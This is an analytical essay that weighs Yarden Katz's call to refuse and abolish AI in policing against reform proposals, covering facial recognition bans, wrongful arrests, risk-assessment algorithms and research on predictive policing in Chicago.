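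Misses can give this protection, but false matches can lead to wrongful arrests. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and young daughters after software wrongly matched him to a robbery suspect. In an interview broadcast on Democracy Now!'s *One Bad Algorithm*, Williams recalled holding the suspect's photograph next to his face, and a detective replying, "The computer says it's you." Police held him for nearly 30 hours. It was the first known wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States. Buolamwini told the programme that in government tests of 189 algorithms, the software was 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American faces than white ones. Software with such error rates might miss a Black protester and give police a stranger's name instead.

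A false match can harm someone who was nowhere near the crime. In April 2019 Sri Lankan police wrongly named Amara Majeed, a student at Brown University in the United States, as a suspect in the Easter bombings, and she received death threats. The University at Buffalo (2024) reports that false identifications of people of colour have led to wrongful charges as serious as murder.

Hassein could answer that a ban would have protected Williams as well as better software would, and would have protected the Baltimore protesters too. That's true, but where police still use facial recognition, people like Williams have a strong interest in fewer false matches, and Hassein's argument gives them little help.

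### Who asked for bans first

Katz told DigiLabour that the experts first wanted companies to fix facial recognition, but "had to change their tune" after activists in various cities demanded bans. The dates mostly support this account. In February 2018 Buolamwini told The New York Times, as quoted by MIT News, "You can't have ethical A.I. that's not inclusive." That May, a coalition of civil rights groups demanded that Amazon stop supplying its Rekognition system to governments. Their letter, published by Human Rights Watch (2018), does not mention error rates. They wrote that people should be free to walk down the street without the government watching them. In June, campaigners took more than 150,000 signatures to Amazon, according to the ACLU's *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018). In an opinion article that month, Buolamwini was still asking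 for "transparency, equity and accountability".

San Francisco banned facial recognition in May 2019. Eight days after The New York Times reported the vote, Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium on police use, citing the ban and the earlier protests. In October, in *Buolamwini Testimony in Support of S.1385 and H. 1538 Moratorium*, Buolamwini (2019) supported a moratorium on all government use in Massachusetts and added Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville to the list of cities with bans.

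Activists did lead, but the division between them and the experts was less clear than Katz suggests. AI Now signed the coalition's letter in May 2018. Campaigners also found error rates useful. Gizmodo reported that in the ACLU's own test, Rekognition mistook 28 members of Congress for suspected criminals. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* describes how AI researchers in 2019 defended Buolamwini and Raji's follow-up audit, which covered Amazon, and called on the company to stop selling Rekognition to police. Twelve days after Buolamwini asked Congress for a federal moratorium, a civil rights coalition did the same. Gutierrez (2019) reproduces the coalition's letter in *LGBT Tech Signs ACLU Coalition Letter Calling for Federal Moratorium*.

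Buolamwini also justified the moratorium to Congress on the grounds that neither vendors nor the police would regulate themselves, a reason that had little to do with activists. She reached this conclusion after very few vendors signed the Safe Face Pledge, a set of voluntary commitments, including one against lethal uses, that she had launched in late 2018. Many of the best-known vendors declined to sign.

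Katz's discussion of *Gender Shades* cites news from October 2019 but not this testimony from May. The omission matters because asking Congress to halt police use is hard to reconcile with Katz's strict definition. Katz could still object that the moratorium was conditional. Buolamwini wanted it to last until Congress had adopted rules for responsible use, and asked for more testing by vendors and the government. Police might therefore have eventually resumed using the technology, with more testing and official rules to justify it.

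In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop developing facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until federal rules were in place. *Joy Buolamwini* (Farley, 2020), a profile for the magazine Fast Company, credits Buolamwini with making Amazon's Jeff Bezos back down. An essay published by the German design school HfG Karlsruhe calls the moratoria a public relations tactic, and traces the demand for a full ban to groups including Mijente and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. Buolamwini told Democracy Now! that the companies' change of course had taken Floyd's murder, street protests and years of organising by civil liberties groups, activists and researchers. Her account seems the most plausible. Amazon had kept selling to police for more than a year after the follow-up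 audit and for two years after the first petitions, so neither had been enough without the protests.

Boston's council voted 13–0 that month to ban the city government from using the technology. Buolamwini, one of the auditors, had spoken to councillors at a hearing on the ban, as did many others, including a seven-year-old who did not want facial recognition at school. Her testimony does not establish that the error rates she reported changed any votes.

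### What more accurate systems mean for the argument

By 2020 both auditors had said that better accuracy would not make police use of facial recognition safe. Gebru thought that it "should be banned at the moment" and that even perfect facial recognition could be misused, according to IAPP's *Google AI researcher suggests facial recognition ban for law enforcement*. Buolamwini told Democracy Now! that more accurate systems would make it easier to turn surveillance against Black and Brown communities. Hassein had written something similar three years earlier.

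Inaccuracy has since become a weaker reason to oppose at least some police systems. When South Wales Police tried out live facial recognition in 2017 and 2018, 91% of the matches were wrong, according to figures from the campaign group Big Brother Watch that Buolamwini gave Congress. In 2025 London's Metropolitan Police reported only ten false alerts in a year in which its cameras scanned about three million faces. Eight of the ten people were Black, so a racial disparity remained. Katz's objection to surveillance applies to everyone the cameras scanned, not just the ten people misidentified. Searches of a large database using a blurred image from a shop camera are likely to be less accurate than London's live system, and could still lead to another arrest like Williams's.

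The U.S. Congress received a federal moratorium bill in June 2020 but did not pass it before its term ended, which left limits on police largely to cities and states. Local bans do not bind federal agents. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement was using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces and check them against government records. A correct match can lead to deportation, as with the fingerprint matching that Mijente had described.

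The European Union has set stricter limits. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. These exceptions depend on why police want to identify someone, so closing the accuracy gaps that *Gender Shades* measured would not exempt a system from the prohibition.

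## Refusal and abolition against reform

In *A Generative Refusal*, the last chapter of *Artificial Whiteness*, Katz calls on people to refuse the concept of AI, the beliefs about knowledge that come with it, and the institutions that sustain it. This goes much further than a ban on facial recognition, which takes one tool away from the police. The institutions are mainly American universities, along with the companies, donors and military agencies that fund their AI centres. Katz suggests dissolving these partnerships and using their resources to repair communities and "rematriate" land, which means returning it to Indigenous peoples. He also does not want a new academic field of "critical" AI studies. In his view, campaigns for "AI for social justice" keep the focus on AI and so give its experts more to do.

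Katz models refusal on an episode in Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*. The crew of the *Bachelor*, a whaling ship full of oil, invite the crew of the *Pequod* aboard to celebrate, but Captain Ahab declines and sails on after the white whale. Following the novelist Toni Morrison, Katz reads Ahab's hunt as an attempt to destroy whiteness as an ideology, and thinks his mistake was to attempt it alone. Katz concludes that people can refuse AI only collectively. Ahab dies within days of turning the *Bachelor* down, so the story illustrates the dangers of refusal more than how to succeed at it.

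### Where the idea of refusal comes from

Katz takes the idea that refusal can be productive from Audra Simpson, whose *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014) is about Mohawk political life across the borders of settler states. Katz acknowledges that Simpson wrote about a different context. The difference matters because a nation that refuses a state's authority has its own political life to sustain, while a computer scientist who leaves an AI institute may have nothing comparable to go to, and the institute can hire someone else.

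Sandy Grande applied the idea of refusal to universities in a 2018 essay, asking academics to turn down awards, appointments and grants that require allegiance to oppressive institutions, and to stop advertising themselves online. Katz cites this advice, the most practical in the chapter, in an endnote.

The chapter offers no policy proposals, and Katz takes the reason from *The Undercommons* (2013) by Stefano Harney and Fred Moten. Harney and Moten argue that academics who oppose the university still seek its recognition. The "undercommons" consists of people who use the university as a refuge and study and plan together without asking for its approval. Katz adds that no university could turn what these people do into a new research centre or a policy.

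Katz's idea of abolition comes from Angela Davis's *Are Prisons Obsolete?* (2003). Davis wants many institutions and strategies that would together make prisons unnecessary, and justice based on reparation instead of retribution. Katz gives only one detailed example of such an institution, in an endnote to *Adaptation, Not Abolition* that quotes a plan by the historian Robin D. G. Kelley to dismantle police departments and have elected community boards run public safety. Staff would live in the neighbourhoods they served and reflect their racial make-up. They would attend workshops on subjects such as domestic abuse and inequality, and would study the neighbourhood's history in about as much depth as an honours thesis requires.

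Several parts of this plan resemble reforms that Katz rejects in the same chapter. Following the sociologist Alex Vitale, he argues that hiring more diverse officers leaves the purpose of policing unchanged, and that departments often treat community-based policing as a way to gather intelligence. Kelley describes the plan as a return to an old radical proposal for community-based policing, but would dismantle the existing departments and give elected residents control of whatever replaced them. A rule that staff must live locally could therefore be part of either the reforms Katz rejects or Kelley's plan, depending on who was in charge.

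Katz told DigiLabour that he had deliberately left the book's programme open-ended because committed groups should work it out together. He left them to decide, among other questions, whether computation should exist at all. He also quoted the abolitionist scholar Ruth Wilson Gilmore's advice that activists should stop looking for a pure way of doing things. In the interview with Sirvent, Katz said that unlearning old ideas was not enough, and that he looked to music and to spaces created by activists for other ways of working together.

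The book's reviewers were more interested in its diagnosis than in its remedy. Gregory Laynor, reviewing Katz in *Information & Culture*, conceded that explaining AI through Melville and Morrison might seem outlandish, but welcomed the challenge to the mystique of the label "AI". Laynor considered the section on the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition the highlight. Clark (2021), in *Book Reviews*, recommended the book to librarians and wrote that, as a Black woman in digital scholarship, she saw colleagues repeating many of the problems it describes. Neither reviewer compared Katz's account of AI Now's work with the work itself, or asked what refusing AI would mean for someone already in jail.

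### The case for using algorithms to empty prisons

Judges will decide whether to release people awaiting trial even if every fairness researcher refuses to help, so refusal may leave the decision to human judgement that is worse than the software. *Abolition by Algorithm*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, makes this case while agreeing with abolitionists that people lose jobs, marriages and years of life because of imprisonment, and that reform cannot remove most of this harm. It disagrees with them about crime, arguing that even moderate across-the-board cuts to police and prisons would increase serious crime, and that poor and non-white people would suffer most from it. One study it cites found that every ten extra officers prevented about one murder, five rapes and twenty robberies a year. Voters seem to worry about this too. Support for defunding the police among Democrats fell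 from 41% in June 2020 to 25% in 2021, after homicides rose.

The article's alternative is "Algorithmic Abolitionism". Software would rank people by the risk that they will commit crimes, and the state would release them in order, starting with the safest and stopping at the point where crime would otherwise begin to rise. The same approach would cut police stops. The article draws these estimates from earlier studies, and the pretrial figures come from the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues that Narayanan cites:

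| Decision | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jailing people before trial | 18.5% fewer people | 41.9% fewer people |
| Paroling eligible prisoners in New York (20% at the time) | 50% released | 80% released |
| Stopping people on the street in New York | 42% fewer stops | 88% fewer stops |

The conservative figure for jail assumes that every defendant judges detained would have offended if released, which is surely too pessimistic. The higher figure for street stops is less reliable because it assumes that the software could find armed people as easily among those the police never stopped as among those they did.

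Human decisions could be much better. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom one algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 62.7% of those released were rearrested. In New York in 2011 and 2012, 43% of street stops had less than a 1% chance of turning up an illegal weapon.

The article also answers the objection that such software would be racially unfair. In a country with a million prisoners, 33% of them Black, and a population that is 12% Black, there would be 210,000 fewer Black prisoners if the prison population matched the general population. If software cut the number of prisoners to 100,000, 40% of them Black, the disparity in percentages would grow, but the number of Black prisoners above a proportionate share would fall to 28,000. Katz has reason to prefer this count to a fairness metric, since it reflects the size of the prison system.

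### What happened when courts adopted risk scores

These gains exist only in simulations. More than 60% of Americans live in places that use some kind of risk assessment before trial, and *Abolition by Algorithm* concedes that none has achieved reductions on this scale. Virginia's legislature introduced risk scores at sentencing to cut imprisonment by 25%, but Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, whose evaluation the article cites, found no net change in the incarceration rate or the length of sentences. Kentucky also hoped to lower incarceration when it adopted scores for pretrial decisions, but Stevenson found only a trivial increase in releases. Judges in both states could disregard the scores, and they often did so or departed from them in ways that incarcerated more people.

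This record is evidence against reformers who expected the scores to reduce incarceration, but it also gives Katz little support. Virginia's scores were meant to shrink the prison population and left it about the same size, so they do not meet his strict definition of "carceral-positive".

The article's remedy is to make the scores harder to ignore. Judges who disagreed with the software would have to explain why in writing, or record their own predictions so that others could check them against what happened. Eventually, the software might make the final decision.

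Abolitionists have good reasons to resist this. Courts would jail people the software classified as dangerous, including some whom judges now release. The article proposes replacing traffic stops with enough speed cameras to make human enforcement unnecessary, and with software that spots illegal window tints and impaired driving. If shorter sentences weakened deterrence, police could compensate by catching more offenders. The software would also be retrained on arrest records. The state might imprison far fewer people while watching everyone more closely. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition complained to Katz in 2019 that people had begun to speak of "abolition" while still talking about dirty data, and he would presumably say the same of this article.

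Abolitionists can also dispute what the crime figures show. A study of police hiring compares cities that gained officers with cities that did not, but Davis's argument depends on how officers compare with the housing, treatment or youth programmes that the same money could have bought. Legislators can also reduce detention without scoring anyone, for example by ending cash bail. But building Davis's alternatives would take many years, and Katz's chapter gives no guidance on how judges should decide whom to jail in the meantime.

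### Non-reformist reform as a test

Many abolitionists support interim changes if they are "non-reformist reforms", which leave an institution smaller or less powerful. According to Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, such reforms prioritise releasing prisoners and returning resources to communities, whereas ordinary reforms stay within what is practical for the existing system. *Abolition by Algorithm* claims that its own programme is a non-reformist reform. It cites the legal scholar Amna Akbar, whose key criterion is whether a reform shifts the balance of power away from the authorities. If the simulations are right, the programme would easily meet the test of making the institution smaller. It is much less likely to shift power away from the authorities, since the police would gain cameras and the courts would gain scores that judges could not easily overrule.

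A smaller proposal for New York is a better candidate. In Vital City's *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York*, Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics at the police department, suggests that AI could help send fewer police officers to emergency calls. The city already has a programme, B-HEARD, that sends other responders to some mental health crises, but it has diverted only about 0.01% of calls, compared with 9% in Minneapolis. Under his proposal, AI would search old calls for ones that did not need the police, and staff would use the results to write new rules for diverting calls. AI would then test the rules, first on past calls and then alongside real call-takers, and play callers in training exercises.

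Diverting calls would reduce the number of people who meet an armed officer during a crisis, so the proposal does well on size. Its effect on power depends on details that Chohlas-Wood leaves open. If the police kept the same budget and staff, officers would have more time for other work, such as street stops. If the money moved with the calls, and the new responders controlled the rules and the recordings, the police would lose some power. The proposal is therefore a non-reformist reform only under certain conditions, none of which concerns the quality of the AI.

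Chohlas-Wood also provides two arguments that an abolitionist could use. B-HEARD is limited mainly by a shortage of staff, which technology is unlikely to fix, so the city might do better to spend the money on responders first. And Chohlas-Wood hopes that working on reform will teach the department to manage AI well enough to use it for "ethical crime-fighting" later. Katz warns about this kind of reform, in which a project to reduce policing prepares the police to do more of it.

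Chohlas-Wood's other idea does worse on the test. Software would search footage from officers' body cameras and send short clips of good and bad conduct to their supervisors. By 2019 the department was storing about two years' worth of video every week, far more than its staff could watch. The software might identify a dangerous officer before somebody died. But the police would own the footage and decide how to act on it. The department announced a trial of such a product in 2023 and has not published the results.

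### One finding of bias and 18 responses

Katz told DigiLabour that the framework of bias "serves state and corporate power". Ziosi and Pruss offer a way to check this claim, because they asked people with very different relationships to the police about the same evidence of bias. The evidence came from an algorithm that University of Chicago researchers published in 2022 to predict where crime would occur in the city. No police department had deployed it. The developers also used their data to study enforcement, and found that arrests rose with crime in wealthier areas, while in poorer areas arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. They concluded that police with limited resources were favouring wealthy neighbourhoods, and recommended allocating patrols according to need.

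Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area: seven from community organisations, six researchers and five from the public sector, including two police officers. They had approached 62 people, many of them found through earlier interviewees. Only eight of the 18 had direct knowledge of the algorithm. Such a small and self-selected group can show a range of responses but not how common each one is.

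Some of those responses are what Katz would predict. Three academic researchers saw the problem as where to send patrols, and one of them said that poor neighbourhoods were both over-policed and under-policed. A police officer denied any bias: "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." The officer also thought AI could help the force market itself as transparent and accountable.

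Others drew the opposite conclusion. The leader of an organisation for people returning from prison, who had personal experience of the system, said that nobody should use such software at all. Several community organisers took the finding as a reason to discuss segregation and decades of underinvestment in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and one asked how the information could help build healthy communities rather than reduce crime. Even one of the algorithm's developers did not want it used to direct patrols.

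Evidence of bias therefore does not necessarily protect the police. People used it in ways that suited their existing politics, and those with more power tended to blame individual prejudice more than the structure of society. This supports a weaker version of Katz's claim, namely that powerful institutions will usually turn evidence of bias to their own advantage.

Katz could reply that the evidence made no difference to the people who rejected the software. Several interviewees said that they learned nothing new from the algorithm, so they might have opposed it anyway. The interviews can't settle this, because they record opinions about a tool that no police force was using. Operation LASER in Los Angeles is better evidence that such findings can matter, since an official audit helped to end it.

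### Refusing AI or building it for other purposes

People who wanted much less policing also disagreed about AI itself. The leader who rejected the Chicago algorithm regarded AI in criminal justice as simply racist. Another interviewee belonged to a research group that had worked with survivors of police violence to build software that sorted complaints about the police and predicted misconduct. Official records listed many of these complaints under headings such as "operation and personnel violation", but the software revealed groups of families describing similar treatment by officers.

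This software is much like the body-camera tool for New York, since both search records for signs of misconduct. But the researchers and survivors hold its results, so it gives the police no new power and may help residents challenge them. It does better on Akbar's criterion than anything in *Abolition by Algorithm*, but a general refusal of AI would rule it out.

Ziosi and Pruss argue that a response centred on affected communities would exclude crime prediction but might include data science based on abolitionist ideas. They also warn against treating all technology in the criminal justice system as equally harmful. Katz is less firm on this point than his call to refuse AI suggests. In an endnote to his final chapter, he writes that earlier research on thought and action might be worth repurposing, and adds, "I don't really know how to do that, but maybe you do."

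Ziosi and Pruss also met with refusal. They had not paid their interviewees, and one, who works with people returning from prison, declined to suggest others they could talk to. The interviewee explained that academics take a community's expertise and never come back. Khan had made a similar complaint to Katz about the complicity of academics, and pointed out that Katz was an academic too.
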